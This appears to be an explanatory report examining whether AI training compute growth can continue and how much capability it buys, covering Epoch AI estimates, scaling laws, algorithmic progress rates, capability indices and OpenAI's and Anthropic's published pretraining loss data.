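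If costs grow 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, they will reach Carey's $20 billion limit for companies around mid-2028, or in late 2029 if they grow 2.4-fold a year. But the limit has since risen. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Carey assumed that a company could afford at most the research budgets of Amazon and Google, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, now spends at about twice that rate. However, much of the money pays for running models for customers, so it isn't all available for a single training run.

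### What may slow it

Training runs can't keep getting longer. Chips and methods improve every year, so a competitor that starts later with better ones may finish a better model before a very long run ends. Epoch AI estimates that, for this reason, runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. The run times of the five largest language models at each point have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend they will reach the limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If run times then stopped growing and nothing made up the difference, growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold. Developers could compensate by using more chips, either in larger data centers or by spreading a run across several.

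There are enough chips for training compute to keep growing at the recent pace for a while. The largest data center on Epoch AI's dashboard, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Training Grok 4 took about 246 million hours of H100 time. Running Colossus 2 for nine months would provide roughly 40 times as much, equal to a little over two years of growth at the recent pace.

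Beyond that, the supply of chips becomes a tighter limit, because training runs can outgrow it only by taking a larger share of it. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, while training compute has grown 5-fold a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That is somewhat faster than sales, but the stock can't keep outpacing them for long if they continue to grow at 2.5-fold.

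Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about 4-fold a year, and Anthropic's probably faster, while the world's grew about 3-fold. If the two companies started with a 20% share and these rates continued, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

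Past that point, growing 4-fold a year would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI chips and data centers every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI concludes that the growth of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon." This is essentially Carey's argument with a slower trend and a later date. Carey allowed for an exception if AI made the economy grow fast enough to pay for the compute. Even without that, rapid growth need not end abruptly, because steady spending would still add chips every year and the chips would still improve.

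### What outsiders can't measure

Since about early 2025, it has been much harder to tell whether the trend is continuing. Epoch AI says it has only limited data after that date on closed models, those not released for download. Grok 4 was the largest known training run in September 2025, when RAND opened the forecasting question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), and Epoch still listed it as the largest a year later. If the record had grown 4- to 5-fold a year from GPT-3, it would have reached between 2 × 10^27 and 8 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, about 4 to 16 times Grok 4's compute.

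Developers may have trained larger models without saying so, or they may have stopped increasing the size of their runs. A shortage of chips makes the second possibility plausible. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Josh You's estimate that a 10^27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 and also needed them to serve users and run experiments. But by the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, so a shortage is a weaker explanation for 2026.

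The individual estimates are also uncertain. Even the figure for Grok 4 depends on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had little more than Anthropic's comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which gave a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative." The errors may also be systematic, since Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models.

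For some closed models, including Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps in a database, but the estimates are unsuitable for measuring how much capability improves with extra compute, because they already depend on an assumption about that relationship.

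## Evidence on how much capability the extra compute bought

Compute growth slowed soon after Garfinkel wrote, and he had expected AI progress to slow with it, at a level that would disappoint people. Checking whether progress slowed is easier than explaining why it did or didn't, because each generation of models had better data and training methods as well as more compute. From 2024 developers also put much more effort into reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Separating the effect of compute from these other changes would roughly require training a full-sized model with today's compute and 2018's methods, which no one has done.

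### Scaling laws

The best-known early measurements of returns to compute came in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues. One of those colleagues was Dario Amodei, co-author of *AI and compute*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's pretraining loss, meaning how badly it predicted unseen text. When they increased model size and data along with compute, the loss followed a simple formula:

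loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), a reduction of about 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, about a millionfold increase. By this formula, the 300,000-fold rise that OpenAI reported in 2018 would cut the loss by slightly less than half.

Returns measured this way are low but dependable, since a given percentage cut in loss always takes the same multiple of compute. That fits Garfinkel's suspicion that people had overestimated how much each increase in compute improved capability. But a small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability. Much of any text is easy to predict, so a model's average loss may improve only slightly while the model becomes far better at predicting the few words that depend on following an argument or doing a calculation.

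### Separating compute from better methods

Researchers often measure gains from better methods in "effective compute", the amount of compute that the old methods would have needed for the same result. If a developer uses 5 times as much compute as last year, with methods that are 3 times as efficient, its effective compute is 15 times as large.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that larger scale accounted for about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models, and algorithmic progress for the rest. Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ quite a lot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Another group estimated about 3-fold, and Amodei guessed 4-fold in 2025. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed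 in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that methods were improving about 4.5-fold a year for useful tasks such as software engineering. It guessed less than 3-fold for pretraining loss alone, partly because developers had shifted effort to reinforcement learning and better data.

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues put the figure at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first needed a common scale, because models outgrow benchmarks quickly and few old and new models have taken the same ones. They borrowed a technique from exam design that gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts

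score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that share no benchmark can still go on the same scale if other models link their tests. Ho and colleagues then estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given ability had fallen.

Their sixfold figure is uncertain because it depends on outsiders' estimates of training compute, which can be badly wrong for closed models, and on how well benchmarks represent ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says only that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. The rate affects how much of the progress can be attributed to compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, compute accounts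 for 59% of the doublings in effective compute, not far from Epoch AI's two-thirds. If methods improve sixfold, it accounts for 47%.

All these figures are based on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but many methods don't. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes experiments on individual innovations. Most of the innovations gave small savings that were the same at any scale, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. Most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency came from innovations that save proportionally more as compute grows. One of these is the transformer, whose advantage over older language networks grows in larger training runs.

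Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to illustrate the problem. Mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If a developer discovers it at the smaller scale and then trains at the larger one, the fourfold gain requires both the idea and the compute, and any division of the credit between them is arbitrary.

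Even over a single year, the measured gain from better methods depends on how much compute is used. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match that model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. With the company's 2025 compute budget of 10^25 FLOP, the gain would be only 2.5-fold, because the old methods could match the new ones with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. So if compute stopped growing, some of the progress that now counts as algorithmic would probably stop too.

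### The pace of capability

Epoch AI uses Ho and colleagues' method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI brought out the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI meanwhile puts the growth of training compute at 5-fold a year throughout, or 2.3 doublings. Crediting all progress to compute, as in the made-up example used earlier to explain Garfinkel's argument, gives

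6 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 2.6 points per doubling for non-reasoning models

14 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 6.0 points per doubling at the frontier since September 2024

This acceleration happened without any known increase in the growth of compute. But the rise from 2.6 to 6.0 doesn't mean that compute became more valuable, because the second figure includes any gains from reinforcement learning and other new methods.

The date and size of the speed-up depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that ECI growth rose by 90% in April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models. It also cites a 40% acceleration in time horizons in October 2024. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures and found no speed-up in one of them, WeirdML V2, which gives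 a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The article suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, so progress may have been fastest on the kinds of work developers trained models to do.

A harder objection is that ECI points have no natural size. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares them to IQ points, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Researchers also design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, so ECI and time horizons could share a measurement error that makes progress look faster. This casts more doubt on the exact ratio of 14 to 6 than on the case against a slowdown, since only a very large error could make a slowdown look like a doubling of speed.

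The frontier trend also combines companies that sped up at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no change then, but in late 2025 they too began improving about twice as fast. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. If so, the faster pace came from adopting a new method, and there is no reason to expect the pace to double again.

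METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's acceleration using company data, most of which it could not publish. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. dprkay thinks the public data points also fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a smaller speed-up of about 1.6 times.

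No capability index reliably covers the years before 2018, so nobody can compare these rates with progress in the period OpenAI studied. The ECI can only compare models linked by a chain of shared tests. AlexNet, Neural Machine Translation and AlphaGo Zero each did a different task, so no such chain connects them to each other or to modern language models. The evidence can show that progress sped up within the 2020s, but not how much capability each doubling of compute added between 2012 and 2018, which was the subject of Garfinkel's first claim.

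### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss data

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which AI companies usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that models gain intelligence by learning to predict a very large body of data and that other techniques mostly harness this intelligence, so companies should track how well their models predict such data. Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with Anthropic's figures. The two companies test on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

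The data make it possible to see how far capability can rise while pretraining loss stays still. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, gives the loss of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
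| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

(Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.)

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140.5, all at a loss of 0.279. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan attributes these gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer can use a low loss to estimate roughly a model's minimum capability, but not its maximum.

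These gains still required plenty of compute for reinforcement learning, but developers started from a low base and could increase it quickly. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute is now so high that it may be impossible to double again. That would resemble what happened after 2018, when researchers had caught up with the available hardware and growth slowed.

OpenAI's loss began falling faster in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis published for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the company's data. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet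 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Ordinary scaling laws imply the reverse. If compute grows at a steady rate, loss falls by the same percentage each year, so the absolute drop gets smaller. Under the 2020 formula, compute would have to double about seven times as often for loss to fall seven times as fast. A company that had been increasing its compute 5-fold a year would have to increase it about 78,000-fold a year, which is not feasible.

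OpenAI may not have been scaling up at that rate, however. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding better methods. Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated methods and then quickly scaled up several times with compute it already had. gw considers this the leading explanation but doesn't claim to know that it happened.

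The figures partly support this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Over the two and a half years from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of about 0.057 a year, roughly a third of the rate since February 2026. Anthropic had no such long flat period, and its acceleration is less clear. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, its best released model, has since reached 0.237. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April, which is roughly twice the earlier rate.

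Part of OpenAI's flat period could also be measurement error. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into the pieces a model predicts. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change would have hidden some improvement. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though the blog's author doubts this.

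Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in early 2026. Techkoll describes a possible reason that three METR researchers offered on 5 December. Models may differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use long outputs, for example by working through a problem in many steps. Benchmark scores depend on both skills. OpenAI could have mainly improved the use of long outputs before 2026 and improved text prediction more afterwards, so that scores rose steadily while loss first stayed flat and then fell. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the o1 and o3 figures well. It also means that a sevenfold faster fall in loss is no reason to expect sevenfold faster progress in what models can do.

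### Frontier models from smaller training runs

Kaplan also reported in his post that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and many used considerably less. Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The Claude models that advanced the frontier a year later must have been more capable than Grok 4, so the largest run does not necessarily produce the best model. GPT-4.5 and o3 were earlier hints of this.

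backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which closes off the possibility that Anthropic had merely moved its compute to the second stage. But Anthropic has not given totals for individual models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models, the company's strongest, to have used more. He considers 3 × 10^26 FLOP possible for Fable 5, which would still be less than Grok 4 used.

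Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability. As 机器之心 reports, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier with no single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He was arguing about how AI companies should limit the pace of development, so he was not neutral, but the low compute totals are hard to explain without large gains in efficiency. The totals also suggest that estimates of algorithmic progress are too low, because if outsiders typically overestimate the compute behind recent models, as he says, they underestimate how much the compute needed to reach a given score has fallen.

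The compute used to train one model is therefore a poorer measure of a developer's resources than OpenAI assumed in 2018. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use it for experiments and to generate training data as well as for the final run. Garfinkel had warned that data on the best-funded projects might be of little use for predicting future progress. Those projects still lead, but much of their advantage may now come from thousands of smaller runs that are missing from the records.

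### What slower compute growth would do

If methods improve sixfold a year, compute contributes just under half of the ECI's 14 points a year, so each doubling of compute adds about 2.9 points instead of 6.0. This supports Garfinkel's view that people credit compute with too much of the progress. But it weakens his prediction of a slowdown, because the rest of the progress could continue without more compute. The table below shows what would happen if training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales, or stopped growing. It assumes that a doubling of effective compute always adds the same number of points and that algorithmic progress continues regardless.

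| Yearly gain from better methods | ECI points a year now | If compute grows 2.5-fold a year | If compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 14 | 10.4 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 14 | 11.1 | 7.4 |
| 10-fold | 14 | 11.5 | 8.2 |

Even with no growth in compute at all, progress would continue at about the pace of non-reasoning models, or somewhat faster.

The weak point is the assumption that algorithmic progress would continue regardless. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. By the same rule, progress on the ECI would fall to about 8 points a year if compute grew 2.5-fold, and to zero if compute stopped growing. As evidence, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and finds a roughly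 linear relationship between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon. This is good evidence that more compute helps when the methods stay the same, but much weaker evidence on whether researchers would stop finding better methods if their compute stopped growing. Anthropic's experience doesn't settle this either, because the company's total spending on compute was growing fast even while many of its training runs stayed below 10^26 FLOP.
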